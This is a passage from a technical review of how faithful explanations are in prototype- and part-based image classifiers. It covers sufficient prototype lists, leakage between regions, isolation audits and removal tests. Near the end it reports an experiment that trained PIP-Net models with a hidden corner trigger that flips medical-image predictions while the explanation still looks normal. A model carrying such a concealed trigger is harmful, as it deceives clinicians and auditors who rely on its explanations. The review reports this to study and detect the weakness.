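A list of ten prototypes is shorter than the average sufficient list on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations in the original ProtoPNet style are misleading for these models. The averages alone do not establish this for cars, where correct predictions needed a mean of only 12.3 prototypes and many may have needed fewer than ten. The evidence for birds is more direct. In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues found that ten prototypes were never enough for a ProtoPNet with 68% accuracy, which needed 427 of its 2,000 prototypes on average.

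No fixed list length would solve the problem, because the number of prototypes needed varies between images. A display that lists only the predicted class's prototypes is even weaker, because it doesn't limit how well the rival classes' parts could match. For image A, it would list the royal beak and crests but not show how well the emperor's beak and neck patch match.

Among photographs, the triangle explanations are shortest for CIFAR-10, but these describe whole pictures rather than parts. The grid has a single cell, so the model compares each prototype with a vector for the whole picture.

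Incorrect predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones on all six datasets with results for them. For birds and for cats and dogs, the triangle average equals the total number of prototype-cell pairs, which for birds is 2,000 prototypes times 49 cells, or 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Incorrect predictions probably need longer explanations because they tend to have small margins, so the explanation has to rule out more. The margin takes almost no time to compute, so length would have to predict errors better than the margin does to be worth the extra work.

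Running time depends on the method. In the 2025 experiments, the hypersphere method exceeded a two-day limit on the four datasets of larger photographs. *Beyond L2*, a follow-up by the same group, gives times per explanation for newly trained ProtoPNets. The top-k method took a second or less on average, and the triangle method took one to four minutes. The hypersphere method took 3 seconds for cats and dogs, 12 seconds for flowers and 41 minutes for birds.

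### Trading the guarantee for a readable length

An explanation with 217 matches is too long for anyone to read to find out why a model chose a species. Soria and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the length a finding about ProtoPNet and not a fault of their method. In the workshop paper, they prioritise sufficiency over brevity and suggest that the latent space may be disorganised, with no clear separation between the prototypes of different classes. In such a model, a short list of matches cannot guarantee the decision.

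Other designs need shorter lists. In *Beyond L2*, PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes on average for a bird photograph, compared with 314 for ProtoPNet. The standard deviation for PIP-Net was 38, so some photographs needed far more than 18.

PIP-Net also allows another method because most weights in its last layer are zero and none are negative. The explanation starts with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. The method then finds the rival class with the highest possible score, given that any unlisted prototype can have a presence score of at most 1. It adds the prototype that lowers this highest possible score the most.

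In the earlier PIP-Net example with a glossy head and a red patch, the red patch has a weight of 8 for "red-winged blackbird". If the explanation does not list the patch, the patch could therefore add up to 8.0 to that class's score.

| Facts listed | Brewer's blackbird | Red-winged blackbird, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy head 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 + 8.0 = 12.5 |
| Glossy head 0.9, red patch 0.05 | 7.2 | 4.5 + 0.4 = 4.9 |

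The head alone does not settle the decision, but adding the near-absence of the red patch makes the explanation sufficient, even though the patch has no weight for "Brewer's blackbird". A sufficient explanation can therefore show evidence against a rival class that PIP-Net's list of positive contributions would leave out. These explanations can be long, however. For birds, the method needed 28% of PIP-Net's prototypes on average, compared with 2.3% for the top-k method.

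A model can also use fewer prototypes for each score. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) calculates each class's score almost entirely from its best-matching prototype. For a photograph of a Laysan albatross, that species' best prototype had a similarity of 4.99 and gave a score of 15.89. The western gull's best prototype had a similarity of 1.92 and gave a score of 5.11. The albatross prototype explains the albatross's score, but not the choice between the two species. If the gull's similarity had been 6.0, its score would have been about 16.0, higher than the albatross's.

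Adding "no other class has a closer match" would rule this out, because the gull could then score at most 13.3. If we ignore the very small weights between classes, the same statement would exclude any other class whose weight is no larger than the albatross's. ProtoSolo therefore comes close to giving a sufficient explanation in one line. Its accuracy was 74.9% on birds, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, and 89.5% on cars, against 86.1%. Its prototypes are patterns across the whole image, so they are less useful for explaining the role of a wing.

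Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) defines a probabilistic version, in which an explanation only has to satisfy

P(the model predicts c | the image satisfies E) ≥ δ

Setting δ to 1 restores the full guarantee when every image has some chance of occurring. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a version that also limits the explanation's length. The probability depends on which images are counted. If 95% of the glossy-headed birds in a collection are Brewer's blackbirds and the model classifies them all correctly, "glossy head" satisfies δ = 0.95. The explanation is short because red-winged blackbirds are rare in the collection, and it omits the feature that distinguishes the two species.

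In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) require a prediction to stay the same under a narrower set of changes. They look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase all the others from the image's latent representation. In their examples, "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction for a photograph of a ship, and "forest" for one of a deer. To keep the search manageable, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes a preserved prediction to another class, and they report experiments that support this.

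Erasing concepts does not test what would happen if features of a rival class appeared. The plain-winged blackbird has no red patch to erase, so "glossy head" could pass this test and fail the stricter one. An image can also have many short explanations. One combination of methods found an average of 548 per image for correctly classified cars, so a display that shows one explanation should not present it as the only reason.

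### What the guarantee does not cover

An abductive latent explanation guarantees the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. It consists of facts about the latent representation and does not show which pixels produced that representation. According to the workshop paper, the explanation relies on the assumption that the network encodes the image properly, and the user cannot see important steps in the calculation of the similarities.

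Suppose a sufficient explanation for the blackbird includes a match of 4.0 between a cell on the wing and the Brewer's blackbird wing prototype. Any image with the same latent facts would be guaranteed the same classification, even if that cell's vector mostly encoded the head or the reeds behind the bird. In that case, "because of its plain wing" would be the wrong reason for the classification.

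## Checking that a part's contribution comes from the part shown

Suppose an explanation attributes a close match with a Brewer's blackbird's wing to the plain wing in the image. This attribution is correct only if the values used to compute the match came from the wing's pixels. Anyone with access to the model can check this by giving the network only the wing, or by painting over the wing and seeing whether the match remains.

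### How leakage happens

In a convolutional network, leakage depends on the receptive field, the window of pixels that can affect one cell of the final grid. One layer of 3 by 3 filters gives each cell a window 3 pixels wide, and a second layer widens it to 5. These networks also shrink the grid between layers, so later filters cover more of the image. After four halvings of the grid, each extra layer of 3 by 3 filters widens the window by 32 pixels.

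*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the window of pixels that can affect a cell covers the whole image on average. The smallest average was about 70% of the image, for VGG19. A cell over the wing can therefore respond to the bird's head or to reeds at the edge of the photograph, even though ProtoPNet draws a box around only the most active 5% of the heat map.

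In a vision transformer, self-attention mixes information from all the tokens into each one within a single block. Part-based models usually compare their prototypes with tokens from the end of the network, after 12 blocks in a common medium-sized transformer (ViT-B) and 40 in a very large one (ViT-g).

Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because it rewards the right species name wherever in the image the evidence came from. Information from the head can also help a network interpret an ambiguous patch of wing.

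### Early tests of prototypes

The first doubts were about what a prototype match means. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) took bird photographs that a ProtoPNet had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to notice. They chose the noise to lower a prototype's similarity in one place and raise it in another. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly more strongly than it had originally matched the head. The model still classified the bird correctly.

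In a second experiment, they trained ProtoPNets on data in which the photographs of half the species were heavily compressed. The similarity scores for those species fell sharply when the test photograph was uncompressed, although people could hardly see the difference. Both experiments show that the model's similarity scores can differ from people's judgments, but neither measures how much of a match comes from outside the region shown.

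In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether displays of a prototype's match highlight the pixels that produced it. They blacked out up to 2% of a photograph, starting with the pixels a display ranked most relevant, and measured how much of the photograph's similarity to the prototype remained. They compared the models' own displays with prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels. The table gives the average share of similarity that remained for test photographs of birds. Lower values mean that the display was better at identifying the relevant pixels.

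| | Model's own display | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoTree's own display was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. It also made the model look more biased than it was. It placed 51.9% of the matched patches almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% under PRP. A prototype that appears to show a leaf, like the one that separated the gray catbird from the black tern, may therefore also respond to the bird beside the leaf.

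The same experiment qualifies the finding about receptive fields, because a receptive field that covers the whole image can still have most of its influence concentrated in a small area. For prototypes in a ProtoPNet built on ResNet50, blacking out less than 2% of the image in PRP's order removed over 80% of the similarity on average. For ProtoTree and for a ProtoPNet built on VGG19, the same drop required blacking out about 7% of the image. The larger area had to be blacked out for VGG19 even though it had the smallest receptive field in Carmichael and colleagues' comparison, so receptive field size is a poor guide to the amount of leakage.

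Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "spatial explanation misalignment" in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. The term describes a prototype match that depends on pixels outside the region shown. The paper also proposes measures of this misalignment and a way to compensate for it in existing models.

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network instead. Their model, PixPNet, limits the receptive field so that each cell depends on only one window of the image, and it displays that exact window. An earlier version of the work, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), notes that a window can be too small or too large for good accuracy. Limiting the window sets its size but does not fit it to the outline of a wing, and it does not help with transformers, whose attention has no such window.

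### Encoding each region alone

These tests did not establish how much a classifier's accuracy depends on leakage. Tomczyk and colleagues designed an "isolation audit" to find out. It works for any transformer that explains its decisions through regions:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.
2. Take the regions that the classifier's own explanation uses. Pass the patches of each region through the network with every other patch deleted from the input, combine the results by the classifier's usual rule, and measure the accuracy again.
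3. Retrain the last blocks and the final layer with the regions still isolated, and measure the accuracy a third time.

The second accuracy shows how well the trained model works when its regions cannot exchange information, and the third shows how much accuracy the same design can recover when it can adapt to this restriction.

The table gives results for the dataset of 200 bird species, on which random guessing is right 0.5% of the time. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt ProtoPNet to transformers. Zhu and colleagues' method builds its prototypes directly from the features of a large pretrained network. SOP (Sum-of-Parts) already encodes groups of patches separately and adds up their scores.

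| | Ordinary accuracy | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

ProtoViT's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, and retraining recovered little. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points but regained nearly all of them, which suggests that its design can work without leakage even though the trained model relied on it. Some of this recovery on birds may have come from step 3 adjusting the last four blocks, since PDiscoFormer's original training leaves most of the network unchanged. On photographs of aircraft, retraining in isolation raised its accuracy from 50.6% to 84.7%, well above the original model's, so adjusting those blocks must have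 helped there.

### Measuring leakage from pixels

The audit concerns the accuracy of the whole classifier. To check the numbers in an explanation, Tomczyk and colleagues also edit the photograph and record what happens to the evidence credited to each region. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that the model reports for region n of photograph x. Let xₙ be the photograph with every other region removed, and x₋ₙ the photograph with only region n removed. The two measures are

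cross-part conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Conflation is the change in a region's evidence when all the other regions are removed. Retained evidence is the evidence a model still assigns to a region after that region is removed.

In the toy classifier that mixed the evidence from the head and the wing, the head term was 0.2h + 0.8w and the wing term was 0.8h + 0.2w, where the head evidence h was 3 and the wing evidence w was −2. Removing a part sets its evidence to zero.

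| | Original | Only this part left | Only this part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head term | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Wing term | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 |

The two terms change by 1.6 and 2.4 when the other part is removed, a total of 4.0. Their original sizes add up to 3.0, so conflation is 4.0/3.0, or 133%. Removing each term's own part leaves evidence of 1.6 and 2.4, so retained evidence is also 133%. Both measures are zero for the classifier that keeps the parts separate.

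The two measures agree here because the toy terms are simple sums. In a real network they can differ widely, so a low conflation score alone does not rule out leakage. Suppose the wing term is the larger of two numbers, 4.0 from the wing itself and 3.5 that has leaked from the head. With only the wing left, the term stays at 4.0, so conflation is zero. Removing the wing lowers the term only to 3.5, so 88% of the evidence remains.

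Both percentages also depend on the zero point of the model's terms. Adding 2 to both terms of the mixed classifier for every class would leave its decisions unchanged but lower conflation from 133% to 80%, because the same changes would be divided by 5.0 instead of 3.0. Calculating the measures from contributions to a margin avoids this problem.

Tomczyk and colleagues applied both measures to 200 bird photographs. They replaced the removed pixels with the image's mean colour, a blurred copy of the image or noise, and the table gives the range of results across these three replacements.

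| | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 47–52% | 76–87% |
| ProtoPFormer | 31–39% | 62–86% |
| ProtoViT | 9–11% | 77–88% |
| PDiscoFormer | 21–43% | 63–108% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8–21% | 80–97% |
| SOP | 2% | 12–20% |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 12–21% | 81–95% |
| IsoPartFormer | 0% | 5.9–18.8% |

In the five competing part- and prototype-based methods, between 62% and 108% of a part's evidence remained after the part was removed. ProtoViT has low conflation and high retained evidence, as in the example with the larger of two numbers. Its regions and their surroundings each seem to contain enough information to produce the match.

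IsoPartFormer's conflation is zero by design, because it encodes each part without the others. It still retains some evidence when a part is replaced, because it encodes the replacement. Retained evidence is highest, at 18.8%, for blurred parts, because blurring leaves the part's colours in place. On small photographs of everyday objects, blurred parts kept 51% of their evidence without any leakage. Mean colour and noise therefore suit this test better than blurring.

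The most informative comparison is with the full-attention version of IsoPartFormer, which has the same parts, prototypes and training objective, but whose tokens can draw on the whole image. With mean colour as the replacement, this one difference raised conflation from 0% to 20% and retained evidence from 6% to 86%. These increases must be due to attention, not the choice of parts.

SOP's groups of patches overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups leaves most of a group's surroundings in place. SOP's low conflation scores therefore do not mean that its groups explain separate regions of the bird.

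### Whether isolated regions are too unfamiliar

A classifier trained on whole photographs has never had to identify a wing on its own, so its accuracy could fall sharply in the audit because the input is unfamiliar, even if little information normally leaks between regions. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls that are relevant to this objection.

The first control treated the whole image as a single isolated region. ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' method kept their ordinary accuracy, and the other two rival methods lost at most about a point. In the two models that allowed the comparison, blocking attention between regions gave the same accuracy as deleting patches. These controls rule out a fault in the procedure, but they do not answer the objection that isolated regions are unfamiliar inputs, because a whole photograph is a familiar input.

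Next, they merged the regions step by step. Zhu and colleagues' method scored 87.8% with all of its regions joined into one and 56.5% with five separate regions. Cutting the same patches into five compact chunks unrelated to the model's explanation gave 64.3%, so the loss does not depend on a particular choice of regions. However, unfamiliar inputs and leakage would both be expected to lower the score steadily as the pieces get smaller.

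Retraining is a better answer because it makes isolated regions familiar to the model, but it recovered only part of the loss for most models. More retraining did not help Zhu and colleagues' method. When Tomczyk and colleagues adapted all 12 blocks, accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 80.3% for the last four blocks alone. The model fitted its training images almost perfectly but got worse on other images.

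The size of the regions also affects accuracy. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the photograph on average, and accuracy was 22.3% even when Tomczyk and colleagues encoded them all together. Replacing them with IsoPartFormer's larger parts raised accuracy after retraining from 15.4% to 44.8%. Much of ProtoViT's drop in accuracy therefore came from the small size of its regions, but even with the larger parts, its accuracy was 38 points lower than usual.

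Isolated parts can support an accurate classifier if it is designed for them. IsoPartFormer's accuracy on birds stayed between 90.9% and 92.5% with two to twelve parts. Together, the controls make it hard to attribute the whole loss in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs. But they do not separate this cause from leakage from outside the parts shown, and Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss as the share of the decision that leaks. For example, ProtoViT's drop of 82 points does not mean that 82% or more of its evidence came from outside those parts.

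The audit can also expose a problem with the regions. Zhu and colleagues' method reached 89.5% accuracy on birds with the larger ViT-g network. But on 300 test photographs, the region it labelled as the bird gave only 9.3% accuracy when encoded alone, while the region it labelled as background gave 90.0%. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the network stores its evidence about the species in the background tokens, and that the bird's tokens retrieve it through attention. Scenery alone is unlikely to identify 90% of birds among 200 species, so the method may also have labelled much of the bird as background. In either case, its explanation credits one region with evidence that comes from another.

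### Evidence from other experiments

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) also found leakage, but by examining pretrained transformers rather than the finished classifiers built on them. The group includes the developers of PDiscoFormer, so its results cast doubt on its own earlier approach.

For each part of a bird, they averaged the tokens located on it and trained a simple linear layer to predict the bird's attributes, such as the shape of its bill or the colour of its wing. If the tokens describe only their own part, the head's tokens should predict the bill much better than the wing's tokens do. Part specificity measures this advantage:

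part specificity = (score using the correct part) − (mean score using the other parts)

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. If the head's tokens predict the head's attributes with a score of 0.50 and the other parts' tokens predict them with a score of 0.48, the specificity is only 0.02.

A low value can occur without leakage, because birds with a black head may often have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on photographs of birds and faces, with each part encoded in isolation. This preserves any correlation between the real parts but prevents information from passing between them.

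| Pretrained network | Birds, whole image | Birds, isolated | Faces, whole image | Faces, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Isolation raised specificity in all seven networks tested with and without it, though only slightly for MAE on birds. The effect was much larger for faces than for birds, probably because a hat and a smile are less related than the colours of a bird's head and wing. Networks designed to keep information local did little better than the others.

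This experiment shows that a wing's tokens contain information about the head, but not that a classifier uses it. The isolation audit tests whether a classifier uses such information, but has difficulty separating leakage from the effects of unfamiliar inputs. Each method addresses a weakness of the other, and their results agree.

Aniraj and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where leakage could lead a doctor to the wrong place. They measured how often the region with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped at all with the area radiologists outlined. With a network pretrained on chest X-rays, isolation raised the average from 53% to 62%, although the figure for lung lesions fell from 43% to 36%. When they trained a model to find the regions and then encode them in isolation, the average rose from 58% to 76%. A version with soft boundaries, which let weak signals through from outside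 each region, averaged only 28%, so partial isolation can be worse than none.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested the pictures shown alongside each part's contribution. They took ProtoViT models trained on birds and replaced every prototype with the most similar patch found in photographs of cars. After further training, the best model still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for the version with bird prototypes. The smallest model's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one of the altered models, the black wing of a bird matched the black door of a car.

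This shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a prototype detects what its picture appears to show. It does not measure leakage, since a car door could match a wing purely because of the wing's own colour. If the pictures were of birds, a reader would have little reason to suspect that the match was based only on colour.

A second experiment by Baniecki and Biecek bears more directly on whether a part's contribution comes from the region shown. They trained PIP-Net models to change their prediction whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of a medical image, while keeping the explanation close to what it would have been without the pattern. In one set of models for skin lesions, the pattern changed 91% of predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images went from 87.6% to 87.5%. In their successful examples, the explanation highlighted patches outside the corner. Because the manipulation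 was deliberate, the experiment does not measure how often such a mismatch occurs by accident, but it shows that PIP-Net's design does not prevent it.

### What it costs to prevent leakage

Tomczyk and colleagues compared IsoPartFormer with its full-attention version on three datasets, using a smaller and a larger transformer.

| | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, full attention | 92.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
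| ViT-B, isolated | 90.7% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| ViT-g, full attention | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| ViT-g, isolated | 91.9% | 91.5% | 93.3% |

Isolation lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points. On six other datasets, the change in the larger model's accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.2. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on the use, but they are far smaller than the rival models' losses when Tomczyk and colleagues isolated those models' regions.

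The isolated model also has higher ordinary accuracy on birds than its rivals, partly because IsoPartFormer crops each photograph to the bird before classifying it. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave Zhu and colleagues' method the same crop, its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.6%, almost equal to the isolated ViT-B model's 90.7%.

The larger drawback is the extra computation. With ViT-g, IsoPartFormer needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a single pass of the same network over the image. Nearly three quarters of the total goes into finding the bird and dividing it into parts. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that their own two-stage model roughly doubles the computation.

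### The dispute over "interpretable by design"

Saralajew and colleagues cite a claim by Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's developers, that inherently interpretable methods always give faithful explanations. The argument is that such an explanation is part of the model's calculation, so it cannot misdescribe the model as an explanation added afterwards can.

Saralajew and colleagues reply that a model like ProtoPNet is at best "partially interpretable". A reader can follow the last step, from similarities to class scores, if its weights are well designed. But a deep network computes the similarities, and nobody can see why it places two patches close together. Xu-Darme and colleagues also conclude that these models are not inherently self-explanatory. Baniecki and Biecek go further and call them "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", with no better guarantee of correctness than an ordinary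 network.

The two sides are partly discussing different claims. ProtoPNet's design guarantees that the class score is the sum of the parts' contributions, and Rudin's argument is sound for that last step. The experiments on leakage concern whether each contribution comes from the image region shown, which the design does not guarantee.

Newer models extend the guarantee further back into the network. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) accept that prototype models often give unfaithful explanations, and in *FaCT* they offer a model they call "faithful-by-design". It learns its own concepts, such as "wheel", and uses B-cos layers. For a given image, each of these layers amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices together gives contributions from the concepts that add up exactly to the class score, and contributions from the pixels that add up exactly to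 each concept's value.

These sums are exact, but the matrix depends on the image. A B-cos layer multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. Take a layer with two pixels, a weight of 0.71 on each, and a power of one. If the pixel values are 3 and 0, the cosine is 0.71 and the first pixel contributes 0.71 × 3 × 0.71 = 1.5. If the second pixel changes to 3, the cosine becomes 1 and the first pixel's contribution rises to 2.1, although the first pixel has not changed. FaCT therefore extends the sum claim to the pixels but does not meet the stricter requirement that a region's evidence depend only on that region.

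IsoPartFormer meets that requirement only if the partition stays fixed, as Tomczyk and colleagues state. The step that finds the bird and divides it into parts uses the whole photograph, so information could still enter through the outlines of the parts. To test this, they painted every part in the mean colour and kept only the outlines. Accuracy from the part terms fell to 0.7%, close to guessing, so the outlines alone give almost no information about the species. The full-attention version still scored 37.5%.

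The background can still affect the result by changing the partition. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background of 200 photographs with that of another image. When they kept the original partition, IsoPartFormer's evidence for each part did not change at all. When they let the system find the bird and its parts again, the prediction changed for 21.5% of the photographs, compared with 18.5% for the full-attention version. Anyone auditing such a system should therefore run the test with the partition fixed and again with it recalculated after each edit.

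## Removing a part and measuring the change in the output

A contribution can come entirely from the right part and still be a poor guide to what would happen without that part. Testing the change claim means removing parts and comparing the results with the explanation. The leakage tests measured the evidence a model still credits to a part after its removal, whereas a removal test measures what happens to the output:

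1. Run the classifier on a photograph and record each part's claimed contribution to a chosen output, such as the margin of "Brewer's blackbird" over "red-winged blackbird".
2. Remove one part, keep everything else the same and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new output from the original. This difference is the removal effect. It is positive if the part supported the output and negative if the part counted against it.
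4. Put the part back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other parts.
5. Compare the claimed contributions with the removal effects across the parts of each photograph, then across many photographs.

The usual comparison is a rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the n parts once by claimed contribution and once by removal effect, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between part i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three parts, a random order matches perfectly one time in six, so a single photograph says little.

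### Why an exact contribution can differ from a removal effect

In the simplest additive model, removing a part deletes its term and changes nothing else, so the part's contribution equals the effect of removing it. This is not true of every additive model. In ProtoPNet, another region can match the prototype instead, as the rear tyre did when the front one was covered. In IsoPartFormer, the weights of the remaining terms change.

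IsoPartFormer divides the weight of its pair terms equally among however many pairs there are. To give each part a single number, Tomczyk and colleagues add half of every pair term that includes the part to the part's own term. These shares add up exactly to the score. But removing a part takes away the whole of its pair terms, and the pairs that remain then count for more. If E is the number of pairs before the removal and E′ the number afterwards, the removal effect is

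Δ = (own term) + (sum of pair terms with the part) − (E/E′ − 1) × (sum of pair terms without it)

For the plain-winged blackbird, the part terms for the margin of "Brewer's blackbird" over "red-winged blackbird" were −0.2 for the head, −0.2 for the body and +3.6 for the wing. If the pair terms are +0.6 for head and wing, +0.3 for body and wing, and −0.1 for head and body, the margin is 4.0 and the wing's share is 3.6 + ½(0.6 + 0.3) = 4.05. Removing the wing leaves only the head and body pair, whose weight rises from one third to one, so its term changes from −0.1 to −0.3. The removal effect is then 3.6 + 0.9 − 2 × (−0.1) = 4.7.

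| Part | Displayed share | Margin without the part | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +0.05 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| Body | −0.10 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| Wing | +4.05 | −0.7 | +4.7 |

The shares add up to the margin of 4.0, but the removal effects add up to 3.2. The head has a slightly positive share but a negative removal effect. Removing it raises the margin because the pair of body and wing then counts three times as much. The rank correlation is still 1, since the wing ranks first, the head second and the body last in both columns.

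On 500 bird photographs, Tomczyk and colleagues compared the formula's predicted effect of removing each part with the effect measured by rerunning the classifier without it. The largest error was 0.015, against an average effect of 2.7, and the rank correlation was 0.9999. The displayed shares alone had a rank correlation of 0.93. The formula is therefore the better guide to what removal would do, although the shares give nearly the same order. The formula works because removing one part does not change the evidence from the others. In a model with leakage, removing the wing could alter the terms for the head and body, and the original explanation would not show by how much.

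### Choosing the output

A removal test can record a class score, a margin, a probability or a changed prediction, and these can give conflicting results for the same edit. IsoPartFormer's class scores are particularly easy to misread because every term is zero or negative. Leaving the pair terms aside, the plain wing's terms were −4.2 for "red-winged blackbird" and −0.6 for "Brewer's blackbird", so removing the wing raises both scores. Someone who recorded only the 0.6 rise for "Brewer's blackbird" would conclude that the wing had counted against the species it most favoured. The margin of "Brewer's blackbird" over "red-winged blackbird" falls by 3.6, which correctly shows that the wing favoured "Brewer's blackbird".

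How much the probability changes when a part is removed depends on the original margin. With only these two species, a margin of 4.0 gives "Brewer's blackbird" a probability of 98.2%. Removing the wing lowers the margin by 4.7 and reduces the probability to 33.2%. If other evidence had raised the original margin to 10.0, removing the wing would still lower the margin by 4.7, but the probability would only fall from just under 100% to 99.5%. A small change in probability can therefore mean either that the part was unimportant or that the other evidence was strong enough to keep the probability high without it.

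Counting changed predictions is even coarser. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed single parts from 60 correctly classified birds, the prediction changed in only 2% of cases. If they had recorded only these changes, the other 98% of removals would have appeared to have no effect. However, someone contesting a decision might ask whether it would have been different without a particular part, and this test can answer that.

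The result also depends on how the comparison is scored. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, averages the squared gap between predicted and observed changes. For the three single removals in the blackbird example, it is about 0.59, mostly because of the body, where zero would be a perfect score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that infidelity and two other common measures can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They break such a test down into the altered inputs it uses, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining results. They argue that evaluators have to justify these choices by how the explanation will be used, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle them. For a display that reads "the wing counts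 against red-winged blackbird", the natural choice is to measure the margin between the named classes and check the sign as well as the rank.

### Taking the part out

Every pixel in a photograph has some colour, so an evaluator who removes a wing has to put something in its place. The measured effect is the difference between the wing's contribution and that of its replacement. If a wing contributes +3.6 to the margin and a grey patch in the same position would contribute +0.5, replacing the wing with the patch would lower the margin by only 3.1.

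Mean colour, blur and noise are the common fills, and each can leave some evidence of the part or add new evidence. The leakage tests showed that blurring keeps a part's colours, so a plain dark wing would stay plain and dark. Filling with the photograph's mean colour has the same weakness if the photograph is dark. Noise destroys the part's colour and shape but adds a texture that no bird has.

With a vision transformer, the evaluator can also drop the patches on the wing without replacing them, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the evaluator has to fill the removed area.

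Tomczyk and colleagues tested IsoPartFormer both ways on 200 bird photographs. The rank correlation between the shares and the removal effects was 0.94 when they dropped a part's patches and 0.90 when they replaced its pixels. They attribute the difference to the model still encoding the replacement pixels as that part. With a smaller transformer (ViT-B), the difference was larger, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.81. Dropping patches suits IsoPartFormer because it already encodes each part without the others. If a model has only processed complete photographs, an image with missing patches may be unlike anything in its training data.

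The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep the original partition after each edit, because an edit can move IsoPartFormer's crop and the outlines of its parts. In a separate test on 200 correctly classified photographs, using only the part terms and a mean-colour fill, the correlation was 0.93 with the partition fixed and 0.62 when the system found the bird and its parts again after each edit. The crop moved in 42% of the edits.

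Keeping the partition fixed tests whether the explanation describes the classifier that produced it, given the parts shown. Recomputing the partition tests how the whole system would respond if someone submitted the edited photograph. An explanation can be accurate by the first test and much less reliable by the second.

### How well claimed contributions predict removal

PDiscoFormer had the highest rank correlation of the six rival methods, at 0.34. The others ranged from 0.04 for SOP to 0.23 for Zhu and colleagues' method. Because SOP's groups of patches overlap, removing one also removes most of the others, so it is hard to tell the groups apart by the effect of removing them.

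Differences in parts, training and removal method could all affect a comparison between models. Comparing IsoPartFormer with its full-attention version avoids most of these problems. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced pixels in both versions and found the following correlations.

| | Full attention | Isolated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Aircraft | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.60 | 0.88 |
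| Everyday objects | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Fine-tuning with full attention makes the problem worse. In an earlier version with the transformer's weights frozen, the correlation on birds was 0.53 with full attention and 0.85 with isolated parts. Fine-tuning the last blocks lowered the full-attention correlation to 0.31 and raised the isolated-parts correlation to 0.90. The full-attention network became more accurate by using the rest of the image, but its part contributions matched the parts' actual effects less closely.

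### Deletion and insertion curves

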